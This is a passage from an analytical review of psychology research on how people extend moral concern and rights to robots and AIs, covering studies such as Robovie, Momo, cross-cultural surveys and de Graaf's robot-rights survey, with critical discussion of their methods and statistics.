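People with a stronger private moral identity were more willing to die for other people, including distant ones, and slightly more willing to die for chimpanzees. They were no more willing to die for ants, reefs or trees. The crowding of private scores near the top of the scale can't explain this pattern, because it would weaken the correlations for humans too. Moral expansiveness was more evenly related to willingness to die for the different targets, which is partly to be expected because its scale includes animals, plants and the environment.

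Ladak and colleagues' participants rated every AI system below an ant for moral patiency. This is the best available reason to doubt that moral identity would do much to increase support for robot rights. If people think robots deserve even less moral concern than ants, a stronger desire to be good is unlikely to make them protect robots.

Moral identity does not reliably widen people's concern, even for other humans. The group of 119 also chose between priorities such as supplying medicines overseas and ensuring that America has the best hospitals. Those with a stronger private moral identity leaned slightly towards the American priorities (a correlation of −0.21 with global concern), contrary to what the 2003 finding suggests. They may have thought that a good person looks after their own community first.

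A final study by Crimston and colleagues dealt more directly with rights. They invited psychology students at an Australian university to write in support of legal personhood for a chimpanzee named Tommy. Among the 89 students in the analysis, those with higher moral expansiveness were more likely to write (a correlation of 0.29). Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of writing by about 6 percent after controlling for empathy, values and private moral identity. Moral identity had no reliable effect, but with so few students the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

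None of these studies included robots. De Graaf and colleagues use moral identity to interpret their survey of robot rights, but they did not measure it. The two surveys below, which looked at who has moral concern for robots, did not measure it either. The case that moral identity matters for robots therefore rests on how it affects concern for people and animals, and that evidence is not encouraging.

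### What does predict concern for AI

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans through Prolific and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. They tested how well sixteen psychological factors predicted nine kinds of moral consideration, from seeing minds in AIs to supporting AI rights. They asked about robots and AIs as one group, including those without bodies and those that don't exist yet.

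Four predictors stood out. The first was *substratism*, or prejudice against AIs because they are not made of biological material. The second was identifying as a science fiction fan. The third was *techno-animism*, the belief that technology can have something like a soul or life of its own. The fourth was positive emotion towards AIs, which combined respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement.

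The table gives standardised coefficients for three of the outcomes. The first column is for excluding AIs from considerations such as fairness, so a positive number means less concern for AIs. In the other two columns, a positive number means people saw more mind in future AIs or had a wider moral circle in general.

| Predictor | Excluding AIs | Mind in future AIs | General moral expansiveness |
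|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.18* |
| Science fiction fandom | −0.36 | 0.30 | 0.07* |
| Techno-animism | −0.38 | 0.28 | 0.02* |
| Positive emotion | −0.29 | 0.19 | 0.08* |
| Seeing humans and AIs as connected | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.00* |
| Seeing oneself as a global citizen | −0.16* | 0.16* | 0.23 |
| Tendency to see humanlike minds in nonhumans | −0.07* | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Variance explained by the full model | 70% | 44% | 17% |

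*Not reliable after correction for the number of tests.

These numbers aren't a fair ranking of the predictors, because Pauketat and Anthis added predictors to their model in stages and each coefficient comes from the stage at which that predictor entered. Science fiction fandom entered early, so its coefficient may include effects it shares with techno-animism or positive emotion. Positive emotion entered last, so its coefficient reflects only what the earlier predictors had not explained.

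Some predictors also nearly restate the outcome. One substratism item reads "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". Anyone who agrees will probably reject the statement that fairness applies to artificial beings too, which is one of the items measuring exclusion. The model explains 70 percent of the variance in exclusion partly because it uses one moral opinion about AIs to predict another. Positive emotion has a milder version of the same problem, because feeling compassion and respect for AIs is already a form of moral concern.

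Science fiction fandom is more informative because someone can agree that "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan" without holding any view about what AIs are owed. It fits the suggestion in the RENFORCE Blog post that people's answers about robot rights depend on the films they have in mind. But the survey can't show that fiction changed anyone's views, because people who already find it easy to imagine a robot with feelings may enjoy science fiction more.

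The techno-animism measure is harder to interpret than its name suggests. One of its three remaining items is the statement that the boundaries between humanity, nature and technology are vague and interchangeable. A person could agree because they use a pacemaker or spend all day on their phone, without believing that either has a spirit.

General moral expansiveness was only weakly related to concern for AIs. It correlated at 0.30 with support for policies that protect AIs and at 0.24 with willingness to campaign for their rights. Support and willingness correlated with each other at 0.77. The first two correlations are probably inflated, because Pauketat and Anthis used a twelve-item version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale to which they had added robots and AIs. Anyone who placed those two entities near the centre of their moral concern would score higher as a result.

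In their factor analysis, ratings of neighbours, refugees, chimpanzees and chickens formed one group. Ratings of robots and AIs grouped partly with support for AI rights and partly with concern for an apple tree. This suggests that people don't simply add robots to the end of a list that runs from neighbours to strangers to animals, so someone can have a wide moral circle that includes refugees and chickens but not robots.

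Supporting AI rights on a questionnaire also requires no sacrifice. At the end of the survey, participants could donate any part of a two-dollar bonus to charities working for nonhumans, including some concerned with the long-term future. They gave 29 cents on average. The strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricted animal products, and most donations went to two animal charities, so the results provide little evidence of what people would give up for AIs.

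### Japan and the United States

General outlook may matter more in some societies than in others. De Graaf and colleagues found differences between continents in their rights survey. *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,979 people in Japan with 1,802 in the United States. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and then rated 13 ways of mistreating a robot from completely acceptable to completely unacceptable. Some were physical, such as shooting at a robot with a pellet gun, and others were insults, such as yelling at it about its cooking. Ikari and colleagues adapted these scenarios from ones about human victims that other researchers had written to test moral foundations theory.

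Japanese participants objected more than American participants, by 0.54 standard deviations. If the answers were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more strongly than a randomly chosen American about 65 percent of the time. The difference is clear, but the two groups' answers overlap a great deal.

A popular explanation is that Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, encourages animism, the belief that everything is alive or has a soul, while Christianity encourages anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the centre of the world. Ikari and colleagues measured both beliefs. Their animism score combined beliefs about objects (for example, that a handmade thing contains part of its maker's soul) with a tendency to attribute humanlike minds to animals, machines and nature. The table gives the standardised coefficients for concern about robots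 in each country, all of which are reliable.

| Predictor | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Animism | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Empathic concern for other people | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Taking other people's perspectives | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Experience with robots and media about them | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Variance explained by the full model | 29% | 17% |

Ikari and colleagues found that people with more animistic beliefs had more moral concern for robots in Japan, but slightly less in the United States. By contrast, Pauketat and Anthis found a strong effect of techno-animism among Americans, but Ikari and colleagues had asked mostly about things other than technology. Perhaps Americans who sense a grandmother's presence in her old coat are less likely than Japanese people to extend that feeling to a robot.

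The two countries did not differ in animism, so the idea that the Japanese care more about robots because they are more animistic fails, at least on this measure. Ikari and colleagues had left out the items about divinity in nature because these were too closely tied to Shinto, and including them might have produced a difference.

Ikari and colleagues call anthropocentrism the main driver of the difference between the countries, but their figures suggest a smaller role. Americans scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on anthropocentrism. Even with the American coefficient of −0.22, the stronger of the two, that would account for about 0.07 of the 0.52 standard deviations between the two countries' averages, or roughly a seventh. Religious belief had even weaker effects, slightly negative in the United States and slightly positive in Japan, and these disappeared once the analysis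 controlled for anthropocentrism and animism.

Ikari and colleagues found that experience with robots predicted less concern in both countries, whereas Pauketat and Anthis found that Americans with more exposure to AI were less inclined to exclude it. This may be because Ikari and colleagues also counted building and programming robots as experience, and people who have done either may find it harder to think of a robot as a victim.

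The difference between the countries might not be specific to robots. Ikari and colleagues did not ask about the same mistreatment of humans, so Japanese participants may disapprove more of rudeness and violence, whoever the victim is. For example, it is rude to tell a robot that it is too ugly to stand at an entrance, even if the robot can't be offended.

Empathic concern, the tendency to feel for people in trouble, was the strongest of these predictors in both countries. Within each country, people who reported more of it tended to care more about robots. This is consistent with Tanibe and colleagues' finding that callous people granted the housework robot fewer moral rights. Yet Americans reported considerably more empathic concern than Japanese participants but objected less to the mistreatment of robots.

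## The reasons people give

Someone's empathy score may help to predict whether they will object to kicking a robot, but not what reasons they will give. To learn which considerations people weigh and give when they judge what is right (their moral reasoning), researchers have to ask open questions and sort the answers. Even then, the reasons people give may not be the ones that led to their judgment.

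### Four accounts of moral reasoning

Kohlberg thought that people's reasons reveal more about their moral development than their verdicts do. He described six stages, grouped into three levels. At the first level, people think about punishment and their own advantage. At the second, they think about other people's approval and about keeping order. At the third, they appeal to social agreements or universal principles, which they may place above the law. His theory predicts the kind of reason people will give, but not their verdict. If we ask about someone kicking a robot, it predicts that a young child will say the kicker will get into trouble, and that an older child will say nice people don't do that. Someone at the third level might ask whether a fair principle would cover robots, and could answer either way.

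The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Wearing a uniform matters only at schools that require it, but hitting a classmate is wrong even if the teacher allows it. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) sets out three tests of a moral judgment based on Turiel's work. The person must say that the act is wrong, say that it would still be wrong in a country where people do it all the time, and give a reason based on harm, fairness or justice. Someone who thinks the kicked robot is a victim should pass all three, while someone who objects only because local rules forbid the kick should accept it in a country with different rules.

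The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people usually reach a moral verdict by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In a standard example, many people condemn a harmless affair between siblings, and often stick to their verdict after running out of reasons. On this view, someone who winces at a robot being kicked will call the kick wrong and say that it hurt the robot. If told that the robot feels nothing, they will keep the verdict and find another reason, such as the owner's loss.

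Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop, groups these intuitions under five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Liberty was later proposed as a sixth. People differ in how much weight they give each. Someone who cares most about fairness might say that the robot had done nothing to deserve the kick, while someone who cares most about authority might say that its owner had forbidden it.

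### Robovie and the closet

According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, the best-known interview study of children and robots began when Rachel Severson, one of the researchers, was watching a science fiction film with colleagues from her lab. A scene with a robot and a closet made them wonder whether a robot was more like a broom or a person.

Ninety children in Seattle, aged 9, 12 or 15, each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. Robovie showed the child an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. A researcher then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair, that the researcher had hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of the dark. The researcher put it in the closet anyway, and an interviewer then questioned the child for about 50 minutes.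 When the interviewer said another child thought someone at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81 percent of the children disagreed.

The table gives the percentage of children who took each view.

| | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
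| Robovie should receive pay for its work | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Robovie should have a vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

Most children thought Robovie had feelings and deserved a fair turn, but very few thought it should be free. The 15-year-olds granted it less than the younger children did, and the 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ reliably in their overall scores.

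The 88 percent for fairness is probably too high, because the children were agreeing with a complaint Robovie had just made about a game, and a child can think someone broke the rules of a game without thinking the robot was wronged. Robovie had also supplied several of the reasons the children later gave. Kahn and colleagues applied all three of Turiel's tests to the question about putting Robovie in the closet, and 31 percent of the children passed, compared with 74 percent when the question was about a person. All the children thought it was fine to put a broom there.

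Children who saw more of a mind in the robot Robovie usually scored higher on the moral questions about it, but eight of the 90 averaged 10.3 out of 14 on those questions and only 1.6 out of 4 on the questions about its mind. Eight children are too few to support a theory, but their scores suggest that some people object to mistreating a robot without first deciding that it thinks or feels.

The answers about ownership are harder to interpret. Only 11 percent of the children said that a person could not sell Robovie. But when the interviewers asked them to imagine an Earth with no humans, only robots like Robovie, where aliens land and take Robovie away, 63 percent said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell it. The wording may explain part of the gap, since "Can a person sell Robovie?" could be a question about what is possible. Also, no human owned Robovie in the alien story, and the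 aliens locked it in a warehouse and made it their servant before selling it, so some children may have objected to theft or cruelty rather than to the sale. Even so, many of the children who would let people sell Robovie evidently did not think that just anyone could.

### A robot hit with a book

Robovie behaved far more cleverly than any robot a family could buy, and sending it to a closet is a mild harm. In *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen (2015) used a cheap toy robot and a more serious harm. Sixty children aged 8 to 9 and sixty aged 14 to 15 met a character called Momo. Half met it as a small robot with a smartphone for a face, and the others met the same face on a phone without a body.

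Momo could tell a joke but often misunderstood questions. After about eight minutes, a visitor came in and asked Momo five times how it was. Each time, it replied as though the visitor had asked how old it was. The visitor said this was frustrating, hit Momo on the head with a book and left. Momo looked dazed and said it had lost some data.

Shen applied Turiel's tests and counted only reasons that concerned the victim itself, so a child who worried about Momo's owner did not pass. The interviewers also asked about hitting a human, a pet and a basic phone in a similar situation. The table gives percentages, and those for the human, pet and basic phone come from children who had met the robot.

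| What the visitor hits | Ages 8–9: wrong | Ages 14–15: wrong | Ages 8–9: wrong for its own sake | Ages 14–15: wrong for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Pet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Momo, the robot | 100 | 90 | 93 | 43 |
| Momo, on a phone | 100 | 57 | 47 | 17 |
| Basic phone | 70 | 47 | 3 | 0 |

The answers about the basic phone help in interpreting any survey that asks only whether harming a robot is wrong. Most younger children said it was wrong to hit the phone, but almost none of them said so for the phone's sake. Nearly all the teenagers objected to hitting the robot, but fewer than half did so for its sake. Among all the children who did not think the visitor had wronged Momo, 36 still rated the blow at least 5 out of 9 for seriousness. All 36 gave reasons about people, with most mentioning the material loss and the rest mentioning someone's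 feelings.

The children who objected for the robot's sake gave different reasons at different ages. Among the younger ones, 79 percent mentioned its well-being and 14 percent mentioned fairness or respect. Among the teenagers, 23 percent mentioned well-being and 38 percent fairness or respect, though there were only 13 of them. Shen notes that children's reasoning about other humans also moves from concrete harm towards fairness as they grow up. Kohlberg would also expect reasons to change with age, but the younger children talked about Momo being hurt, and hardly any of their reasons fit his first level, such as the visitor getting into trouble.

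Many children thought a robot's feelings could be real even if they were programmed. An eight-year-old said, "I think robots have feelings because how they built them." A 14-year-old argued that if the code makes robots feel sad, "then they are still sad, even if it's being like controlled". Just over half of the 13 teenagers who objected for the robot's sake gave a reason of this kind. Shen counted these as moral reasons, along with simple statements that Momo had emotions. If both kinds of reason are excluded, the share who thought the visitor had wronged the robot falls to 77 percent of the younger children and 30 percent of the teenagers. The age gap remains, and the children's experience with robots, phones and computers did not explain it. Shen suggests that teenagers may understand better what a robot is, or may be better at looking past a dramatic blow to think about what the visitor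 hit.

Even on the stricter count, 53 percent of the children who met Momo thought the visitor had wronged it, compared with 31 percent who thought Robovie was wronged when it was put in the closet. Momo was much cruder than Robovie, so the kind of harm may matter more to children than how clever the robot is. But the two studies also differed in their procedures and in the children's ages, and the children in both came mostly from white families in or near Seattle.

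Shen also asked about two rights. Of the younger children who met the robot, 69 percent said it had a right not to be experimented on, compared with 3 percent of the teenagers. Hardly anyone in either age group said it had a right not to be bought and owned. But only 10 percent of the younger children and 20 percent of the teenagers granted pets that right, and everyone in both groups thought hitting a pet was wrong for the pet's own sake. So children who say people may own a robot are not thereby denying that people can wrong it.

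### What adults can imagine

Questions about hitting and closets mostly bring out concerns about harm and fairness. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* examined whether adults could apply the other moral foundations to robots. Banks asked 442 Americans to write short stories about the robot Ray. There were twelve prompts, one for good treatment and one for bad treatment under each of six foundations, and each person received three of them. Banks grouped the actions in the stories into themes. The table gives the most common theme for each prompt and the number of times it came up.

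| Foundation | Good treatment | Bad treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Being friendly to Ray (126) | Attacking it physically (131) |
| Fairness | Treating it like a human (84) | Keeping it apart from people (108) |
| Loyalty | Becoming its friend (106) | Exploiting it (73) |
| Authority | Deferring to it (99) | Resisting it (41) |
| Purity | Keeping it clean and intact (123) | Damaging its body (68) |
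| Liberty | Helping it become independent (97) | Restricting its movement or contacts (66) |

Some stories put Ray in a human's place. In one, a restaurant hostess leaves it out when she counts a party of four. Other writers considered harms specific to a machine, such as treatment that voids its warranty. Some wanted to keep Ray pure by protecting it from news of crime and violence, and one suggested showing it the wholesome television comedy *Leave It to Beaver*.

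Banks concludes that treating a robot well largely means treating it as a person, and treating it badly means reducing it to a thing. This fits the stories about care, fairness and loyalty best. It fits the stories about authority less well, because many of the people who deferred to Ray wanted its help or information.

The stories show that people can think of a robot version of every foundation when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted, since each prompt named the foundation. Banks also excluded answers that rejected the prompt's premise. An answer saying that nobody can betray a machine would therefore be missing from the table, although many people may believe it.

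### Three videos of robot abuse

In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) let people reject the premise. They showed each of 201 participants one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, and asked open questions, such as whether the robot's treatment was morally acceptable. In one video, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the other two, people laugh at a robot and kick and push it until it falls. One of these robots is a humanoid, and the other is a simpler two-legged machine.

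Participants also completed a questionnaire on the five original moral foundations. Yang and colleagues subtracted each person's average score for loyalty, authority and purity from their average for care and fairness. They called the result progressivism and split the participants into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half.

Anger about the abuse averaged 3.77 across all participants, and was about 1.1 points lower for the spider than for either of the other robots. People were also less willing to accept the spider as a companion, and less willing to confide in it than in the humanoid. The two-legged robot and the humanoid did not differ reliably on any of these measures. The robot's shape did not reliably affect people's willingness to be physically close to it, for example by standing next to it. Moral foundations mattered only for this measure, which averaged 5.97 in the half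 of participants with higher moral foundations scores and 5.46 in the other half. But willingness to stand beside a robot is hardly a moral judgment, and the higher-scoring half was not reliably angrier about the abuse.

The apparent effect of shape may come from what people did to the robots. Tearing off legs does more damage than kicking, but several people took it for an engineering test. One participant "wondered how many legs it could lose and still move". Laughing at a robot and knocking it over looks like bullying, and several viewers called it that. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also have to show viewers the spider robot being kicked and mocked.

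Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's human likeness determines whether people extend moral concern to it, and that moral foundations shape how they reason about it. The first conclusion depends on the comparison with the spider. The second depends on their reading of the written answers, since they found no significant interaction between robot type and moral foundations. With about 200 people spread over six groups, they could have missed a modest interaction. But the quoted answers don't divide neatly by moral foundations either, because people in both moral-foundations groups who saw the humanlike robots criticised the abusers' characters.

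### For the robot, the owner or the abuser

It is more useful to sort the quoted answers by whose interests they mention. Some people expressed direct concern for the robot. One "felt bad for the poor little dude", and another wrote that the robot "was being seriously mistreated". Nearly all such answers came from people who had watched the kicking.

Others gave reasons based on property. One called the destruction of the spider a "waste of materials", and another objected to mistreating "expensive property". Property could also be a reason to oppose new protections. One person wrote that robots "already have protection" under "property law".

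A third group judged the people in the video. "It is a bad reflection on the people kicking it around," one wrote, and another asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" These answers support the earlier suggestion that readers condemned Dr Richardson for stabbing George because of what it revealed about his character. People who have just watched someone kick a robot seem to arrive easily at Kant's argument about cruelty to animals, and it can lead them to support legal protection even if they think the robot feels nothing.

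Some answers don't fit any one group. A participant who condemned "treating things that can't fight back like this" may have been thinking of the robot, the bully, or both. Plenty of people had no objection, including one who answered "Nothing, its a robot" when asked what went through their mind.

The most revealing answers came from people whose moral judgments didn't match their feelings. One person who had watched the spider lose its legs judged this morally acceptable but added, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." Haidt's theory accounts well for a feeling the person couldn't explain. But it also predicts that the judgment will follow the feeling, and this person instead judged according to a belief about machines. Another participant went with the feeling and called the kicking cruel, "although it is still a machine". Robots may be an unusually good subject for studying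 this conflict because most people can readily dismiss what they feel by telling themselves that the robot is only a machine, which they can't do when someone kicks a dog.

### Does thinking it over change minds?

If belief can overrule feeling, encouraging people to feel more or to think with more detachment might change what they grant to machines. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) tested both in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*. They asked 273 Americans to read about an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, that works in a factory under unpleasant conditions until its owners shut it down as obsolete. They told one group to imagine how the emulation felt, told a second to stay objective and detached, and gave a third no special instructions. Everyone then rated how much moral concern they should show emulations, from 1 to 7.

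| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Imagine its feelings | No instructions | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Closeness to the emulation | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |

The instructions changed how people felt but not how much moral concern they expressed. They made no overall difference to prejudice against artificial beings either. In a companion experiment about a farmed pig, 271 people also showed no overall change in moral concern.

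To explain this, Ladak and colleagues split the effect of staying objective into parts. Compared with imagining the emulation's feelings, staying objective reduced empathy and closeness, and these reductions were linked to lower moral concern (−0.07 and −0.05 respectively, on a standardised scale). The rest of the effect was positive (0.14), so the total was close to zero. They suggest that detachment helped some people reason that what a mind is made of doesn't matter morally.

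The positive part of that idea needs the same caution as the apparent dehumanising of George. People who felt just as sorry for the emulation despite instructions to stay detached were probably more sympathetic to begin with. Ladak and colleagues advise against a confident causal reading of this part of the analysis. People told to be objective rated their own objectivity only slightly higher than people given no instructions did (3.72 versus 3.33 out of 5). Participants also did not find the story very believable.

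The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a brief appeal to empathy will win machines more moral concern, but it didn't really test reflection, because nobody had to defend a view or answer an objection. The children who met Robovie came closer to that, since the interviewers sometimes pressed them to explain themselves. Kahn and colleagues report that the children largely kept to their views for the whole hour. They may have had good reasons, or, as Haidt would expect, their views may never have depended on the reasons they gave.

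## Which rights people would grant, and on what grounds

Most of the children who met Robovie thought it had feelings, but very few thought people could not own or sell it. People can evidently object to one act against a robot without granting it other rights. Researchers therefore have to ask about a list of rights to learn which ones people would grant.

*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* lists 20 rights that robots might be granted. De Graaf and colleagues asked 200 Americans about them in April 2020, then 97 people in Europe (mostly in Italy, Spain and Germany) and 142 from Asia (mostly from China, South Korea and Singapore) in May 2021. About half of the 439 respondents knew little or nothing about robots, and nearly three quarters rarely or never came across one.

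### Turning human rights into robot rights

Fifteen of the 20 rights come from United Nations agreements on human rights, and three come from a draft declaration of animal rights. The right to enter into contracts comes from company law, and the right to store and process data from recent writing about AI and the law. Robots don't eat or fall ill, so de Graaf and colleagues reworded many of the rights to suit machines.

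| Original idea | Version for robots |
|---|---|
| Food | Access to energy |
| Physical and mental health | Updates and maintenance |
| Education | Developing new capabilities |
| Freely chosen work | Selecting and blocking the services it provides |
| Life | Forming its own biography |
| Freedom from torture | Freedom from abuse |
| Trade unions | Collectively pursuing robot interests |
| Reproduction (animals) | Copying itself |
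| Not being killed (animals) | Not being "terminated indefinitely" |

They added "indefinitely" because switching a robot off may not be like killing it if its personality returns with the power.

Some of these translations change the meaning of the right as well as its wording. A right to food protects people from hunger, but a robot with a flat battery may not be missing anything. An update might benefit the owner more than the robot, or replace the personality that the right to a biography is supposed to protect.

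A separate part of the survey tested 21 reasons for granting robots rights. For each item, people first imagined a robot with some feature, as in "Suppose that robots can see, hear, smell, and taste." For that item, they then judged how convincing it would be to grant robots rights when they can perceive the world around them. Other reasons included pain, language, super-intelligence, a humanlike appearance and convenience. The researchers left out consciousness because the idea is too complex. The items referred to rights in general, so someone who found pain a convincing reason may have been thinking of protection from abuse rather than the vote.

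### Voting and electricity

De Graaf and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the answers about rights and found two groups. The first contained thirteen *sociopolitical rights*, with the highest loadings for voting (0.985), standing for election (0.936) and owning property (0.875). The second contained six *functional rights*, with the highest loadings for updates and maintenance (0.871), energy (0.765) and freedom from abuse (0.713). They dropped the pursuit of happiness because it belonged about equally to both groups. People were much more favourable to functional rights, which averaged 5.02 out of 7, than to sociopolitical rights, at 3.47.

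Two rights don't fit the names "functional" and "sociopolitical" well. The right to a fair trial fell among the functional rights, though robots don't need trials to work. The right not to be terminated fell among the sociopolitical rights, though a robot can't function after it is permanently shut down. Perhaps people were partly thinking about what humans would lose by granting each right, but the survey didn't cover this, so it is only a guess. Robots that could vote, own property and copy themselves might take a good deal of power from us, and owners would lose the ability to scrap robots that had a right not to be terminated. We would give up less by granting robots electricity or a fair trial.

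According to de Graaf and colleagues, about 80 percent of people agree that robots should have energy and updates, process the data they collect, and be free from abuse. They don't give percentages for the separate rights, and the figure may be the share of respondents (79 percent) who fell into the two more favourable of their three groups. It is still believable, because if scores in each group followed a bell curve, the published averages imply that about 81 percent of respondents scored above the midpoint for functional rights as a whole, compared with about 35 percent for sociopolitical rights.

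### What people accept as a reason

The reasons also formed two groups. *Cognition reasons* included moving around, using language, paying attention, learning and having memories. *Compassion reasons* included having feelings, pain, pleasure and loving people. People leaned towards accepting the compassion reasons, which averaged 4.62, and rejecting the cognition reasons, which averaged 3.73. Many of the cognition reasons describe things that machines can already do, so anyone who accepted moving around as a sufficient reason would have to grant rights to some existing machines.

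"Compassion" is a misleading name for this group of reasons, because having a conscience (0.907) and weighing moral considerations (0.821) loaded on it at least as strongly as pain (0.821). Those two are abilities of a moral agent, and they don't make a robot any easier to hurt. People who found pain convincing also tended to find conscience convincing, so Bentham's ground for rights and the personhood ground ended up in the same group. When compassion reasons predict support for rights, we therefore can't tell whether moral patiency or moral agency explains that support.

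### Three groups of respondents

De Graaf and colleagues then used cluster analysis to sort respondents with similar answers into three groups. The names "generous", "middle" and "sceptical" in the table replace the researchers' longer labels. The researchers used Malle's scales of mental capacities to measure beliefs about what future robots will be able to do.

| Average rating | Generous (99 people) | Middle (245) | Sceptical (93) |
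|---|---|---|---|
| Robots will feel | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 |
| Robots will think | 5.12 | 3.93 | 3.10 |
| Robots will perceive and communicate | 6.35 | 5.75 | 5.23 |
| Compassion reasons | 5.96 | 4.90 | 2.47 |
| Cognition reasons | 5.15 | 3.84 | 1.94 |
| Functional rights | 6.21 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| Sociopolitical rights | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 |

Even the generous group was not strongly convinced that robots will feel, but it clearly favoured giving them sociopolitical rights. The sceptical group leaned against giving them even functional rights.

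Americans were more common than expected in the generous group, people from Asia in the middle group, and Europeans and people over 55 in the sceptical group. De Graaf and colleagues advise against reading the regional differences as cultural. The samples also differed in age and education, and the Asian participants came from a different recruitment website.

Within each group, the researchers looked for the beliefs and reasons that best predicted willingness to grant rights. The next table lists standardised coefficients.

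| | Generous | Middle | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociopolitical rights | Robots will think, 0.420; cognition reasons, −0.188 | Robots will feel, 0.437 | Robots will think, 0.537; cognition reasons, 0.421; uniquely human traits, −0.246 |
| Variance explained | 23% | 19% | 41% |
| Functional rights | Robots will perceive and communicate, 0.367 | Robots will perceive and communicate, 0.278; compassion reasons, 0.200; human nature traits, 0.151 | Robots will think, 0.304; compassion reasons, 0.222; cognition reasons, 0.209 |
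| Variance explained | 14% | 17% | 25% |

For sociopolitical rights in the middle group, which was the largest, the analysis kept only one predictor, belief in robot feeling, with a standardised coefficient of 0.437. With a single predictor, this coefficient equals the correlation, so its square is the share of variance explained (0.437² = 0.191, or 19 percent).

In this group, one standard deviation was 1.22 points for belief in robot feeling and 0.93 points for sociopolitical rights. With a coefficient of 0.437, the model predicts that someone who rates robots' capacity to feel 1.22 points above the group's average will score 0.41 points higher on rights (0.437 × 0.93), or 3.75 instead of 3.34. It predicts the neutral score of 4 for someone who rates robot feeling at about 4.5, nearly two points above the group's average. Belief in robot feeling, as the survey measured it, did not account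 for the other 81 percent of the variance in the group's rights scores.

In the generous and sceptical groups, the belief that robots can think was the strongest predictor of willingness to grant them sociopolitical rights. This makes some sense, since voting and managing property require judgment, not the ability to feel pain. The thinking scale also seems to correspond to Malle's "moral and mental regulation", which covers having values as well as deliberating. If so, people in these groups may have been responding partly to moral agency rather than to intelligence alone, as the personhood view would predict.

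### Why the contrast between the groups is weak evidence

The analysis only weakly supports the conclusion that one kind of person grants robots political rights based on their capacity to feel and another kind based on their capacity to think.

De Graaf and colleagues grouped people by their answers about rights and reasons, then tried to explain the answers about rights within each group. This is a problem because the grouping had already separated people who differed in their support for rights, which left less variation to explain. The published averages imply that about 64 percent of the variation in support for sociopolitical rights lies between the three groups. The 19 percent for the middle group is therefore a share of the modest differences left within it.

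They also chose the predictors with a stepwise procedure, which first adds the predictor that most improves the prediction, then the next best, and stops when no remaining predictor adds enough. If belief in feeling and belief in thinking overlap, the procedure can include the slightly stronger predictor and leave out the other. So the result for the middle group doesn't show that belief in robot thinking was irrelevant there. Overlap can also give coefficients unexpected signs. Sceptics who expected robots to think were more willing to grant sociopolitical rights, but those who expected robots to have uniquely human traits, which include intelligence, were less willing. De Graaf and colleagues treat this negative coefficient as a real relationship, but it may appear only because both predictors are in the same model.

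The best reason for caution is that the pattern seems to depend heavily on how the researchers grouped people. The 2021 version of *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* used only the 200 Americans and divided them into four groups, partly by age and experience with robots. Belief in robot feeling predicted sociopolitical rights in two of these groups, compassion reasons in another, and cognition reasons in the last. Belief in robot thinking did not predict them in any group. The same Americans make up almost half of the 2022 sample, where belief in robot thinking was the leading predictor in two of three groups.

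The division between sociopolitical and functional rights was more consistent. It was nearly the same in both analyses, except that in 2021 the right to a fair trial did not clearly belong to either group.

An analysis of the whole sample would have been more informative. Based on a calculation from the published averages, support for sociopolitical rights probably correlated at 0.5 or slightly more with belief in robot feeling across all respondents, and about as strongly with belief in robot thinking. People who expect robots to think or feel more tend to favour more rights for them. We can't tell from the survey which of the two beliefs matters more.

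### A right or a maintenance schedule

De Graaf and colleagues acknowledge that people may have accepted functional rights easily because they saw these rights as operational requirements, like servicing a lift. If so, the high support for rights to energy and updates is weak evidence of what people think robots are owed.

The regressions give this reading some support. In the generous and middle groups, the best predictor of functional rights was the belief that robots can perceive and communicate, which has more to do with being useful than with being vulnerable. However, people in the middle group also granted more functional rights if they found compassion reasons convincing or expected robots to have warmth and emotions, so some of them may have been thinking of the robot's interests. Researchers could check this by asking whether a family wrongs the robot by going on holiday and letting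 its battery run down.

### Correcting misconceptions about rights

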